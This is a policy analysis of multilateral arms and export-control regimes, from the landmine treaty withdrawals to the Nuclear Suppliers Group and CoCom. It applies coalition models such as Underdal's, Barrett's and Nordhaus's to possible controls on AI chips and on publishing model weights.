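For more than 25 years no state left the landmine treaty. Then Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew with effect from 27 December 2025, Finland from 10 January 2026 and Poland from 20 February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Lithuania had also left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

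The five governments argued that they could not deny themselves a defensive weapon that their likely attacker would use. Any treaty on autonomous weapons that leaves Russia out would face the same argument, probably sooner. Drones already cause a large share of the deaths in Ukraine, and a defender without autonomous weapons would be at a disadvantage from the first day of a war.

Losing five of more than 160 parties does not amount to a collapse of the mine ban. Norway also borders Russia and decided to stay, so a shared border doesn't by itself determine whether a state leaves. The states that left gave the required six months' notice, which suggests that they still took the treaty's legal force seriously. But they were also among the members most likely to need mines, and a ban that loses such members mainly binds states that find it easy to follow. Burkhalter, a journalist at swissinfo,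 wrote before the November conference that opening talks on autonomous weapons would show that states could still agree on limits despite such setbacks.

All five are still parties to the weapons convention's 1996 protocol on mines, and so is Russia. The protocol's rules are much weaker than a ban. They require anti-personnel mines to be detectable and restrict those that don't deactivate themselves. Finland can therefore lay mines again, within those limits.

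### Staying in Geneva or leaving

That protocol is a fair example of what consensus can achieve. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all accepted it, though none of them has accepted the full ban. The weapons convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an even better example. States agreed to it before armies had widely deployed such lasers, and all five permanent members of the Security Council later joined. If Russia and the United States ever accept limits on autonomous weapons, they are more likely to do so in a forum where they can refuse limits they dislike.

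Keeping a rival state in the forum guarantees little by itself, however. Russia belonged to the mines protocol and still laid mines in Ukraine. The successes are also old. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted by Løvold, argues that consensus in the convention was once an aspiration but is now a requirement for anything to happen. In November, supporters gave up the protocol and prohibitions they had sought, along with the word "negotiate", and Russia made no binding commitment in return.

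Judging by the landmine and cluster munitions talks, a treaty negotiated elsewhere could set clearer rules within about a year and a half. It would bind only the states that join, though it might make manufacturers and arms buyers outside it more cautious. But it would be harder to enforce than those treaties. Inspectors can count mines in a depot, but they can't be sure a drone will keep waiting for an operator's approval, because a software update can remove that requirement. Stigma also works best when outsiders can tell which weapon killed someone, and investigators may struggle to prove that no human chose the target.

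Neither route looks promising for restraining Russia and the United States directly before 2028. Supporters can still prepare an alternative while attending the talks in Geneva. This seems better than waiting without one, since objectors would then lose nothing by stalling. Shortly before the conference, Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a "parallel process", with the 1997 and 2008 treaties as models.

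No government appears to have taken up the idea between the end of the conference and 5 December 2026. Rauf, speaking to Deen days after it ended, thought the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to leave, but that a new process would depend on how the 2027 and 2028 talks went. Two weeks of silence is not much evidence either way, since Norway announced its cluster munitions talks as soon as the 2006 conference failed, but Canada waited five months to issue its landmine invitation.

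## Does a smaller group get a stronger agreement?

A smaller group can usually agree on stricter rules, because it can leave out the state that wants the weakest ones. Whether those rules achieve more depends on how much of the problem the excluded states control and how they react. For controls on AI hardware, a small group probably does better as long as its members hold most of the supply and nobody else can quickly replace what they withhold. The case for a small group is much weaker for agreements to limit what states build for themselves.

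### Why the most reluctant state sets the terms

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the basic problem in a 1980 book on Atlantic fisheries. Under his "law of the least ambitious program", states that need every significant party's agreement to regulate something will adopt only what the least enthusiastic party accepts.

In *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, Hovi and Sprinz identify three assumptions behind the law: a decision needs the consent of every state it will apply to, governments choose by weighing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains. Underdal also assumed that governments judge a measure on its own merits, with no payments or threats attached, though he accepted that these sometimes work. In the 1980s, for example, European governments isolated Britain over a directive on pollution from large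 combustion plants by compensating its former allies, and Britain gave way.

In 1998 Underdal added that only "pivotal" states, those an agreement cannot do without, have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases came into force even though the United States had rejected it. This matters a lot for AI hardware, because a state can have the power to block a forum's decisions even when the task can be done without it. Russia can block a Wassenaar decision on chipmaking tools, but it makes almost no advanced tools itself.

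When talks on a new subject fail, each state acts as it chooses, which suits the state that is reluctant to agree. But once a rule exists, a veto can block its repeal, so consensus favours the state that most wants to keep it. Hovi and Sprinz give the example of the UN sanctions on Iraq. Any permanent member of the Security Council could have blocked them in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member could block their removal. For the same reason, Russia can't remove old entries from the Wassenaar list by itself.

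### Starting with the willing

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom proposed starting an agreement without the reluctant states. They assumed that states differ in how much cooperation they want, and that the members' preferences determine how demanding an agreement is. Reluctant states therefore weaken the terms if everyone joins at the start. If the states that want the most cooperation begin alone, and admit others only once those states want something close to the existing terms, the agreement can grow without becoming much weaker.

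A consensus rule partly helps this plan because it lets the founders veto any attempt to dilute their terms. But it also lets each newcomer veto any later tightening, which is a serious drawback for a list of chips because such a list goes out of date quickly.

The willing states also need a forum for their agreement. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, describe how dissatisfied coalitions use one institution to challenge another, combining protest with threats to leave and the creation of alternatives. They distinguish regime shifting, which moves an issue to another existing body, from competitive regime creation, which sets up a new one. Australia's transfer of the test ban text to the General Assembly fits regime shifting, and Canada's landmine process looks like competitive regime creation.

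The argument depends on the coalition having a believable alternative. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* adds that a split reduces the gains from cooperation at first, but that accepting this loss shows the dissatisfied states are serious. This can later lead the two institutions to accommodate each other. A split seems most likely to sway a holdout that values the old forum, as Russia reportedly values its seat at Wassenaar. A state that is happy to see the rules fail has little reason to compromise.

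### Why friendly states may stay out too

The remaining states may still prefer to let others bear the costs. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, models this problem with identical countries and a benefit that no country can be excluded from. In the simplest version, cooperating costs a country *c* and adds *d* to every country's payoff, including its own. Since *c* is larger than *d*, no country would cooperate alone.

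Barrett looks for "self-enforcing" agreements, which no member gains by leaving. The members must also be willing to carry out any punishment they threaten, even though they could renegotiate. The only punishment available to them is to stop cooperating, which hurts them too.

Suppose there are five countries, with *c* = 4 and *d* = 3. If all five cooperate, each gets 5 × 3 − 4 = 11. But the agreement that survives has only two members, who get 2 each, while the three outsiders get 6 each without cooperating. A third country's payoff would fall from 6 to 5 if it joined. If either member left, the other would stop cooperating too, and everyone would get zero.

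In this model, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above *c/d*. With a cost *c* of 149 and a benefit *d* of 1, even 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each gains only 1. Barrett concludes that nearly universal agreements can be self-enforcing only when the total gains from cooperation are small.

For an export control, the free rider in this model is not the rival but a friendly supplier that keeps selling while benefiting from the security other countries' controls provide. Chip suppliers, unlike the countries in Barrett's model, are far from identical. A country that holds most of a market knows the control will fail without it, so it has less reason to free-ride. A small group of major suppliers may therefore be sturdier than the model implies.

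In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls the general pattern the "small coalition paradox". In the version with ten identical countries, the countries form five pairs. Their average carbon price is twice what it would be without an agreement, but only a fifth of the efficient level.

### Making it costly to stay out

Nordhaus's solution is to penalise outsiders. Members of a climate club would set a minimum carbon price, such as $25 a ton, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus estimates that with a 2% tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion a year if it alone stayed out. Its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to other countries. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) also proposes tariffs on non-members, with easier terms for developing countries with low emissions but not for the largest emitters.

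The proposal assumes that governments maximise national economic welfare and that outsiders won't retaliate, because members would first amend trade law to forbid it. Neither assumption is safe for AI chips, since governments often put security ahead of economics and China can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. A country that bans an export also loses sales, whereas a modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it.

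Members of a climate club also want outsiders to join, whereas suppliers who deny chips to a rival usually don't want that rival as a member. The club idea suits third countries better, because suppliers could offer chips to governments that agree to prevent resale to the rival and refuse chips to those that don't.

Governments did something similar with nuclear weapons. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the nuclear powers as a cartel that offers other states a reward *a* for giving up the bomb and threatens a sanction *d* if they refuse. A state joins if *a + d* is at least *z − c*, where *z* measures its rivalry with a neighbour and *c* is the cost of building the bomb.

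States with weak rivalries needed only the standard terms of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while others needed a separate deal. When South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off supplies to a Korean reactor and promised to keep its troops in the country, and the sale fell through. A few states, such as India and Pakistan, wanted the option of nuclear weapons so much that the cartel left them out and penalised them.

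A small group is therefore not the only alternative to a weak agreement, because the keen states can sometimes win over a reluctant one by offering incentives. But Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same incentives wastes some on states that would have joined for less, while separate deals take more negotiating.

Verdier assumes that the cartel acts as one player, that everyone knows each state's costs, and that the cartel's threats are credible. The model leaves out that the United States and the Soviet Union were the only suppliers of nuclear fuel until 1977, which let them demand the same inspections from states outside the treaty as from those inside. Exclusion works less well once others can supply the goods.

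### How backfill weakens a control

Backfill occurs when outside suppliers sell what the controlling states refuse to sell. It differs from smuggling, in which a member's own goods reach a forbidden buyer through intermediaries. Governments can tackle smuggling by policing their exporters, but they have much less power over a foreign company that makes a substitute.

The amount of backfill depends on how much spare capacity outsiders have and how quickly they can build more. It also depends on whether they need parts or tools from the controlling states, which could refuse to supply those as well. Less powerful replacements also restore less computing power, so if outsiders replace 60% of the denied chips with chips half as powerful, the buyer recovers only 30% of what it lost.

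Extensive backfill can leave the controlling states worse off than if they had imposed no controls. The buyer still gets the goods, while the outside supplier gets the revenue and can spend it on improving its product. That risk also gives exporters at home a good argument against controls.

Barrett discusses a problem similar to backfill in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. A ban would have achieved little if production had moved to countries outside the treaty, so the parties threatened trade sanctions against non-parties, which made staying out unattractive. Such a threat can work on a neutral supplier that trades heavily with the group, but it works less well on a rival that the group has already cut off from trade.

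### A worked example

These numbers are invented for illustration. Five states supply a dangerous technology. Four would accept a control of strictness 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. The fifth, the rival, has 30% of the supply and would accept only 2. In this example, a control's value is its strictness multiplied by the share of supply it covers, minus whatever restricted supply outsiders replace.

With all five inside, consensus lowers the strictness to 2, but the control covers everything, so its value is 2 × 1.0 = 2. Without the rival, strictness is 8 and coverage is 0.7, so the value is 8 × 0.7 × (1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of the denied trade that outsiders backfill. This is 5.6 with no backfill, and the smaller group does better until *b* reaches about 0.64.

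The result changes with the rival's share of supply:

| Rival's share of supply | Small group's value with no backfill | Backfill at which its advantage disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 8.0 | 75% |
| 10% | 7.2 | 72% |
| 30% | 5.6 | 64% |
| 50% | 4.0 | 50% |
| 70% | 2.4 | 17% |
| 75% | 2.0 | 0% |

The result also depends on how strict a control the rival would accept. If it would accept a strictness of 4 and its share is again 30%, the small group loses its advantage once backfill reaches 29%. If it blocks every control, the full group achieves nothing, so the small group does better unless backfill reaches 100%. Russia's position on some emerging technologies at Wassenaar seems closer to a complete block.

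For chips, the relevant figure is the rival's share of a particular step in production. A country might make a large share of the world's older chips but none of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Few states supply the hardest steps, so a rival is likely to be near the top of the table for those steps, and outsiders would struggle to replace even half of the denied supply within a few years. For older chips, the rival may be near the bottom, and a small group would achieve little.

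The drawback of this concentration is that leaving the rival out removes its veto but can still leave a dominant supplier with one in practice. Suppose one of the four members holds 50% of the supply and refuses to take part. The other three cover only 20%, and their control is worth at most 1.6, less than the weak agreement that includes everyone.

States may be able to combine the two groups. Members of an export control regime can apply stricter controls than the common list requires, so all five could agree on strictness 2 while four of them go up to 8. The value is 2 + 6 × 0.7 × (1 − *b*), which is 6.2 with no backfill and never falls below 2. With these numbers, the combination beats both alternatives unless backfill is total. But it requires the rival to keep accepting the common rule after the others have formed a group against it.

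### Where the example breaks down

The example measures trade that suppliers refuse, so it does not apply when the danger comes from what the rival builds itself. Suppose the strictness scores instead measured caps on each state's own AI systems. If the harm added up across states, as it does with carbon emissions, four states with strict caps would still prevent much of it. If a single uncapped system could cause the whole harm, the weakest cap would determine the result. An agreement that held four states at 8 but left the rival at 0 would then be worth 0, and the weaker agreement that held all five at 2 would be better because it would be worth 2.

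The example also assumes that the four keep their promises. Yet a ban makes the buyer willing to pay more, so the better the control works, the more each member can earn by cheating. Barrett argues that an agreement that can deter members from leaving can also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is act as if it had left. But he assumes that everyone can see what the others do.

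Verdier's model is more realistic because it allows violations to go undetected. If the probability of escaping detection is 80%, a state that cheats has only a one-in-five chance of losing its reward and incurring the penalty, so the two together would have to be five times as large as with perfect detection to deter cheating. Chips are small and often pass through several companies, so detection is likely to be far from perfect.

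A good record of compliance would not show that members would also comply with a stricter agreement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996, as Barrett recounts, that states comply with most treaties because they avoid deep commitments. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes thought that states comply mainly because of international norms. Even if the Chayeses are right, four members that faithfully apply a control of strictness 2 might not keep to one of strictness 8, which would cost them many more sales.

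Backfill also changes over time, because exclusion gives the rival a reason to invest in substitutes and guarantees its manufacturers a home market. Suppose the rival's share is 30%, and backfill is 10% in the first year and rises by ten percentage points a year. The small group does worse than the full group from the seventh year, but its cumulative value stays ahead until the thirteenth. A government that needs a few years to prepare its defences might accept this, while one that wants to deny the technology permanently should be more cautious. The rival would probably have made some of this investment anyway, so the controls would not cause all of the later backfill.

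## How did the Nuclear Suppliers Group work with rivals inside it?

The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and for about twenty years their rivalry barely affected it. Both had large nuclear arsenals and wanted few other countries to have any. The rules they agreed on covered sales to countries without nuclear weapons and did not restrict their own weapons. The group became harder to run once its biggest members started to see India and Pakistan as useful partners and customers.

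### From an Indian test to a London meeting

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, using plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with heavy water from the United States. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, already required inspections of exported nuclear material and equipment. But it did not cover technology such as designs, and France, a major supplier, had refused to sign it.

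US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger chose a small, quiet meeting of the main suppliers over a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). American officials approached Moscow in October 1974. They were unsure how the Soviet Union would feel about being the only communist state among American allies, but by December it had agreed to attend.

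The Soviet Union had its own reasons to join. It had given China nuclear assistance from 1955 until it cancelled the cooperation in 1961, and China tested a bomb in 1964, as Hibbs (2017) recounts in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Each superpower also worried about its own clients, the Soviet Union about East Germany, Cuba and North Korea, and the United States about West Germany, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

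France was harder to recruit. French officials feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel, and that its members would press France to change its policies. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France, so in April 1975 Kissinger promised this US ally three concessions: the group would keep its meetings confidential, not apply its decisions to existing contracts, and decide by consensus, which gave every member a veto.

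Seven governments met in London that month and completed guidelines in November. Britain, Canada and the United States also wanted suppliers to require inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear activity, but France refused. After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, blames the gap mainly on the French position, although President Carter's administration had also turned its attention to a separate study of nuclear fuel.

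By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan might be trying to buy inverters, which change the frequency of an electricity supply. Most inverters have ordinary industrial uses, but some run at frequencies high enough for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The group's export control list did not include them, and without meetings Britain had to ask other manufacturing countries for help one at a time. Britain was wary of asking Moscow because it feared Moscow might use the request for political gain in Pakistan.

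Cold War mistrust limited cooperation, but less than one might expect. Hibbs reports that both superpowers pursued a case in which a West German exporter used false declarations to send Soviet heavy water to Pakistan and India. Soviet authorities then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water in batches just below the 1,000-kilogram threshold for controls.

### What the rules require

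The guidelines start from a "trigger list" of items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, their fuel and enrichment equipment. Exporting any of these triggers a requirement for safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The buyer's government must also promise to protect the item from theft and not to use it for a nuclear explosive. It needs the supplier's consent to pass on the most sensitive items.

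In 1992 members added a second list, for dual-use items, after Iraq, an NPT member, had secretly bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make equipment on the trigger list. Members also adopted a no-undercut rule for dual-use exports. The group's own history, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the dual-use entries as narrowly worded to cover only "significant" and "controllable" items.

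In 1992, members also adopted the rule France had blocked. They agreed not to make significant new nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless it accepted safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activity. Until then, a country could accept inspectors at an imported reactor while keeping them out of a plant it had built itself. The NPT recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, so the rule covered India and Pakistan. France had changed its mind after the discovery of Iraq's programme and joined the NPT that August. Members still allowed exceptions for safety and for existing contracts.

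Members maintained the lists despite the consensus rule. They agreed on 54 amendments in a review that ended in 2013, with both Russia and China in the group. Russia's obstruction since 2022 has not stopped this work entirely. Members changed the lists in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026). These changes can be very small. One in 2025 adjusted the temperature range for a type of gas-cooling machine, according to slides from the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026).

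### How India got its exemption

Russia was the first to test the 1992 rule. It planned to sell reactors to India and argued that a 1988 agreement exempted the sale. The United States asked for proof that the agreement included a commercial contract for the reactors. Russia provided none and went ahead. In 2001 it sent fuel to an Indian power station under the safety exception, though nearly all the other members thought this broke the guidelines.

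The United States changed sides in 2005, when it announced plans for nuclear trade with India, partly to build a counterweight to China. France and Russia also wanted to sell reactors there, so three of the group's most powerful members now favoured an exemption.

The group, then 45 members, failed to agree at a special meeting on 21 and 22 August 2008. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance, according to The Asia-Pacific Journal's *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver*. They wanted conditions, including an automatic end to supplies if India tested another bomb. India rejected that condition, and Russia and France did not want a committee to make such a decision for them, Varadarajan (2008) reported.

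The compromise relied on a statement by India's foreign minister on 5 September, which repeated India's voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing. Norway, the Netherlands and others suggested that the exemption refer to this statement. The final text therefore permits exports to India's inspected civilian facilities "based on these commitments and actions", according to Nonpro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008). The exemption has no automatic cut-off, though members can meet if they think it necessary. Several governments recorded their discomfort, and a diplomat told Varadarajan (2008) that no member then intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment.

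American pressure mattered at least as much as the wording. Austria and Ireland were among the last to give in. China had reportedly encouraged them and called for another round of talks, according to Pacific Forum. President Bush then reportedly spoke to China's president, Hu Jintao, and the Chinese delegation stayed away on the final day. China therefore avoided both approving the exemption in person and being blamed for blocking it. Lewis (2008), an American arms control specialist, wondered what Washington had traded for China's absence.

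The exemption is now hard to repeal, like any existing rule in a consensus body, but each supplier can still decide whether to sell. Australia, for example, did not agree to supply uranium to India until July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*).

### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group in 2004, after selling Pakistan two reactors at Chashma. It told members that it would keep supplying those reactors with fuel, but did not mention plans to sell more. In 2010 it announced two more reactors and said that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disputed this, and China, like Russia before it, produced no evidence of an earlier contract. By 2017, Hibbs reports, the group had stopped actively pursuing the matter, and China was building more reactors in Pakistan.

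China's defence depends on the principle that new rules do not cancel old deals, which Kissinger had promised France in 1975. Suppliers probably would not have joined without some such protection. But members never settled what counted as an old deal or who had to prove it, so a supplier could stretch a general agreement to cover reactors that nobody had yet ordered. Because the group decides by consensus, it also could not collectively find against China unless China agreed.

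Both sales placed the reactors under IAEA inspection, so they did not amount to handing over weapons technology. But they weakened the rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear activity to inspectors. After 2008, it was hard for the United States to defend that rule against China because it had obtained an exception for its own partner.

### India's application for membership

The exemption lets India buy nuclear goods but gives it no say in the group's decisions. Members have discussed admitting it since 2011. Under their published criteria, NPT membership is a factor to consider, not a requirement. In June 2016 they met in Seoul and agreed only to keep discussing how states outside the treaty might take part, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016).

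China objected that India is outside the NPT, but it had earlier linked India's membership to China's own exclusion from the Missile Technology Control Regime, which suggests that principle was not its only motive. Some participants told Hibbs that China feared membership would help India's campaign for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

Pakistan has also applied, and members worried that India would veto its rival's application once admitted. Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador to the IAEA, got India to agree in principle not to do so. The agreement did not affect China's existing veto over admissions.

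By the end of 2016 the United States may have won over nearly all the doubters other than China. Ireland, which has the same formal veto as China, gave way within weeks in 2008, but China has held out for ten years. In June 2026 India was still collecting expressions of support, most recently Slovakia's promise of a "constructive approach" (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). The group has admitted no new members since 2013.

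### Would the same approach work for AI?

The group worked best when rival members wanted to refuse to sell to the same buyers and could identify what those buyers needed. It also asked little of the nuclear powers. Stewart found that one of Britain's aims in 1975 was to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and other nuclear powers probably had similar aims.

An AI version of the group would need a buyer that the United States and China both want to refuse. Terrorist and criminal groups are the obvious candidates, since someone who used AI to design a pathogen or disable a power grid could harm either country. Nuclear controls offer a precedent for this too. A State Department paper warned in 1974 that even "subnational groups" might one day threaten the United States with nuclear violence, and the suppliers extended their guidelines to nuclear terrorism in 2002. Two years later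 the Security Council required every state to adopt laws against non-state groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction, even though any permanent member could have vetoed the measure.

It is less clear what an AI trigger list would contain. Advanced chips are easy to identify, but controlling them does little against a small group, because running a copy of a leading model takes far fewer chips than the huge number needed to train it. Such a group needs the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. These are files, and once a company publishes them, licensing officers cannot stop further transfers.

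Suppliers could instead agree not to publish the weights of models above some threshold of dangerous capability, and to protect those weights against theft. The nuclear guidelines' requirement for physical protection is a reasonable precedent. But a model's ability to help a terrorist is much harder to measure than an inverter's frequency, and further training can change what a model will do.

A more serious objection is that the leading AI powers mainly want to restrict each other. According to SIPRI, the United States has tightened controls on advanced chips for China since 2018, both to slow China's military progress and to keep its own technological lead. China is unlikely to help run controls meant mainly to deny it chips. Such controls need a group that doesn't include the target, such as the Australia Group, where neither Russia nor China is a member.

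The superpowers cooperated despite their Cold War rivalry, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out cooperation. But neither superpower lost much advantage over the other by refusing to sell Pakistan an enrichment plant, whereas a country might lose more from a ban on publishing powerful AI models. A company that is behind may publish its models to attract users, so a ban would hurt it more than a leader that sells access to its models. Its government might then do as France did in 1975 and join only if the rules didn't restrict its industry.

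Rivals therefore seem to share a narrow interest in stopping non-state groups. That interest could support an agreement to secure or withhold a few especially dangerous models, and perhaps to exchange warnings about suspicious customers, while the rivals continued to compete over chips outside it. Even this agreement could weaken if a government came to value a group it was supposed to refuse, as governments came to value India and Pakistan. That seems less likely with terrorists than with states, although governments do sometimes arm militias.

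Timing may matter as much as interests. The suppliers agreed their first guidelines 18 months after India's test, and their dual-use list about a year after the 1991 Gulf War led to the discovery of Iraq's programme. Officials had already been working on the problem in both cases. An American committee had proposed talks among suppliers two months before the Indian test, and governments had discussed dual-use controls throughout the 1980s. If an AI disaster creates the same urgency, governments that have already drafted a list can act much faster.

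## What did regimes built without the rival achieve?

Two groups of suppliers excluded governments they distrusted and agreed on controls that those governments would probably have blocked. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted trade with the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. The Australia Group has coordinated controls on the ingredients and equipment for chemical weapons since 1985, and later added biological weapons. In both groups, every member still had a veto. CoCom probably made Western technology slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to obtain, but nobody has shown that it caused the Soviet lag in technology. The Australia Group's clearest achievement is that many countries outside it use its control lists.

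### How CoCom worked

The United States, Britain and France planned CoCom in the late 1940s, and it began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. It eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1979) doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that its members had ever written their agreement down.

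Members kept one list for munitions, one for nuclear items and one for industrial goods. Most disputes were about the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as computers and jet engines. It had three parts:

- goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries
- goods they could sell up to a fixed quantity
- goods they could sell if they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale

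The number of embargoed items rose from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by July 1958, partly because European members wanted more trade with the East.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. National representatives met weekly to consider these requests, and an exception needed unanimous approval. This gave members much more control over each other's trade than today's regimes do, since a Wassenaar member can't veto another member's sale.

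### How the allies used their vetoes

The member most eager to trade could keep an item off the list, but once members had listed it, the strictest member could block any exceptions or its removal.

The United States was usually CoCom's strictest member. In 1977 CoCom considered 1,087 requests for exceptions and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those cases. The low rejection rate understates American influence, because another 176 requests were still pending. Members were supposed to decide within 18 days, with extensions allowed, but American auditors found that the United States delayed more requests than other members did, and for longer. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop approving any exceptions for the Soviet Union.

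European officials suspected that the delays helped American companies. The United States led in computers and made about half of all exception requests, so it often seemed to be requesting the same kinds of sales it delayed for others. French officials complained more generally that members blocked a sale until their own companies could offer the same product. An American expert panel looked for evidence that the United States had used exceptions for unfair commercial advantage and found none, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987).

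The panel also thought members should keep unanimity for adding items but relax it for removing them. Otherwise one member could force the rest to keep a control they no longer believed in and would enforce badly.

CoCom members could bypass an ally's veto by declaring a "national interest exception" and selling despite the objection. They did this about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments didn't submit difficult cases.

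The United States also tried changing the forum. In 1962 it wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It knew Britain would refuse in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO. This avoided Britain's veto, and West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts. But Britain ignored the NATO decision and British companies still made pipe, while Italy and Japan also sold similar pipe. Soviet factories increased production as well, and the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year.

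### Who paid for the embargo

In CoCom's early years, the United States could put a lot of economic pressure on its allies. It gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid in 1949, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end American aid to countries that sold embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. No president carried out the threat. American officials could approve an exception for an ally in CoCom, which gave the president grounds to continue the aid.

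By 1955, American allies' trade with the Soviet bloc was worth more than the aid they received from the United States. *The Crumbling Embargo* describes how their machinery trade with the bloc grew rapidly in the 1960s, while the United States kept stricter controls than its allies did. American companies complained that they lost sales and communist buyers got the technology anyway.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg case

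The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Under a 1981 deal, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, supplied a Leningrad shipyard with four milling machines for about $17 million. Each could cut metal along nine axes at once. CoCom's rules prohibited sales of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that these had two.

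Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computer controls and told its government they were for simpler machines. Toshiba Machine sold four more milling machines in 1983, disguising them as drilling machines, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014).

The other members apparently never had a chance to veto the sales, because the companies misled the two governments that should have referred the sales to CoCom. CoCom had no inspectors of its own. By one account, an employee of a Japanese trading firm exposed the deal after trying to blackmail his colleagues. By another, the US Defense Department discovered the deal after noticing that Soviet submarines had become quieter.

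CoCom couldn't punish anyone, so governments imposed the penalties. Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Both countries then tightened their export controls with American help.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. In *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, Merton traces one $30 billion estimate mainly to an exaggerated claim that the United States would have to replace its whole fleet of nuclear submarines.

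### Why CoCom ended

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Allied governments and American companies were already pressing for looser controls, and Western governments now wanted Russia as a partner. Members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994. Two years later they joined Russia and others in founding the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia has since used its veto against them.

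The United States also lost its say over allied exports. When China began a national chipmaking programme, Project 909, in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment before US regulators had finished discussing applications from American companies, according to CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*. CoCom might not have stopped these sales even if it had survived, because its members had agreed in 1985 to process exceptions for China faster.

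### Did CoCom slow the Soviet Union down?

In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet semiconductor industry was eight or nine years behind the American one. But the agency judged that export controls were only "possibly" a factor and put more of the blame on poor production and management, Merton reports.

*U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Even studies designed to measure how export controls affected Soviet technology found no substantial evidence of a large effect. The technology gap also stayed open after the United States relaxed its controls in 1969, but this comparison is fairly weak because CoCom's embargo continued throughout.

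Soviet industry often made poor use of what it could buy legally. Xerox sold the country 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found that 85% of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand. Denying a ministry more machines probably made little difference if it couldn't use the ones it had.

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, take the opposite view and conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", despite extensive smuggling. The United States usually aimed to keep a lead of some years, not to stop Soviet progress. A lag of eight or nine years fits that aim, but the lag alone doesn't show what caused it.

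The evidence on smuggling can also support either side. Soviet officials estimated that about 70% of the items they acquired in the West in the late 1970s were under export controls, according to the National Academies, so CoCom failed to keep many controlled goods from reaching the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union also employed several thousand officers to collect Western technology and lobbied hard against the controls, and it would have had little reason to do so if they had not hindered it.

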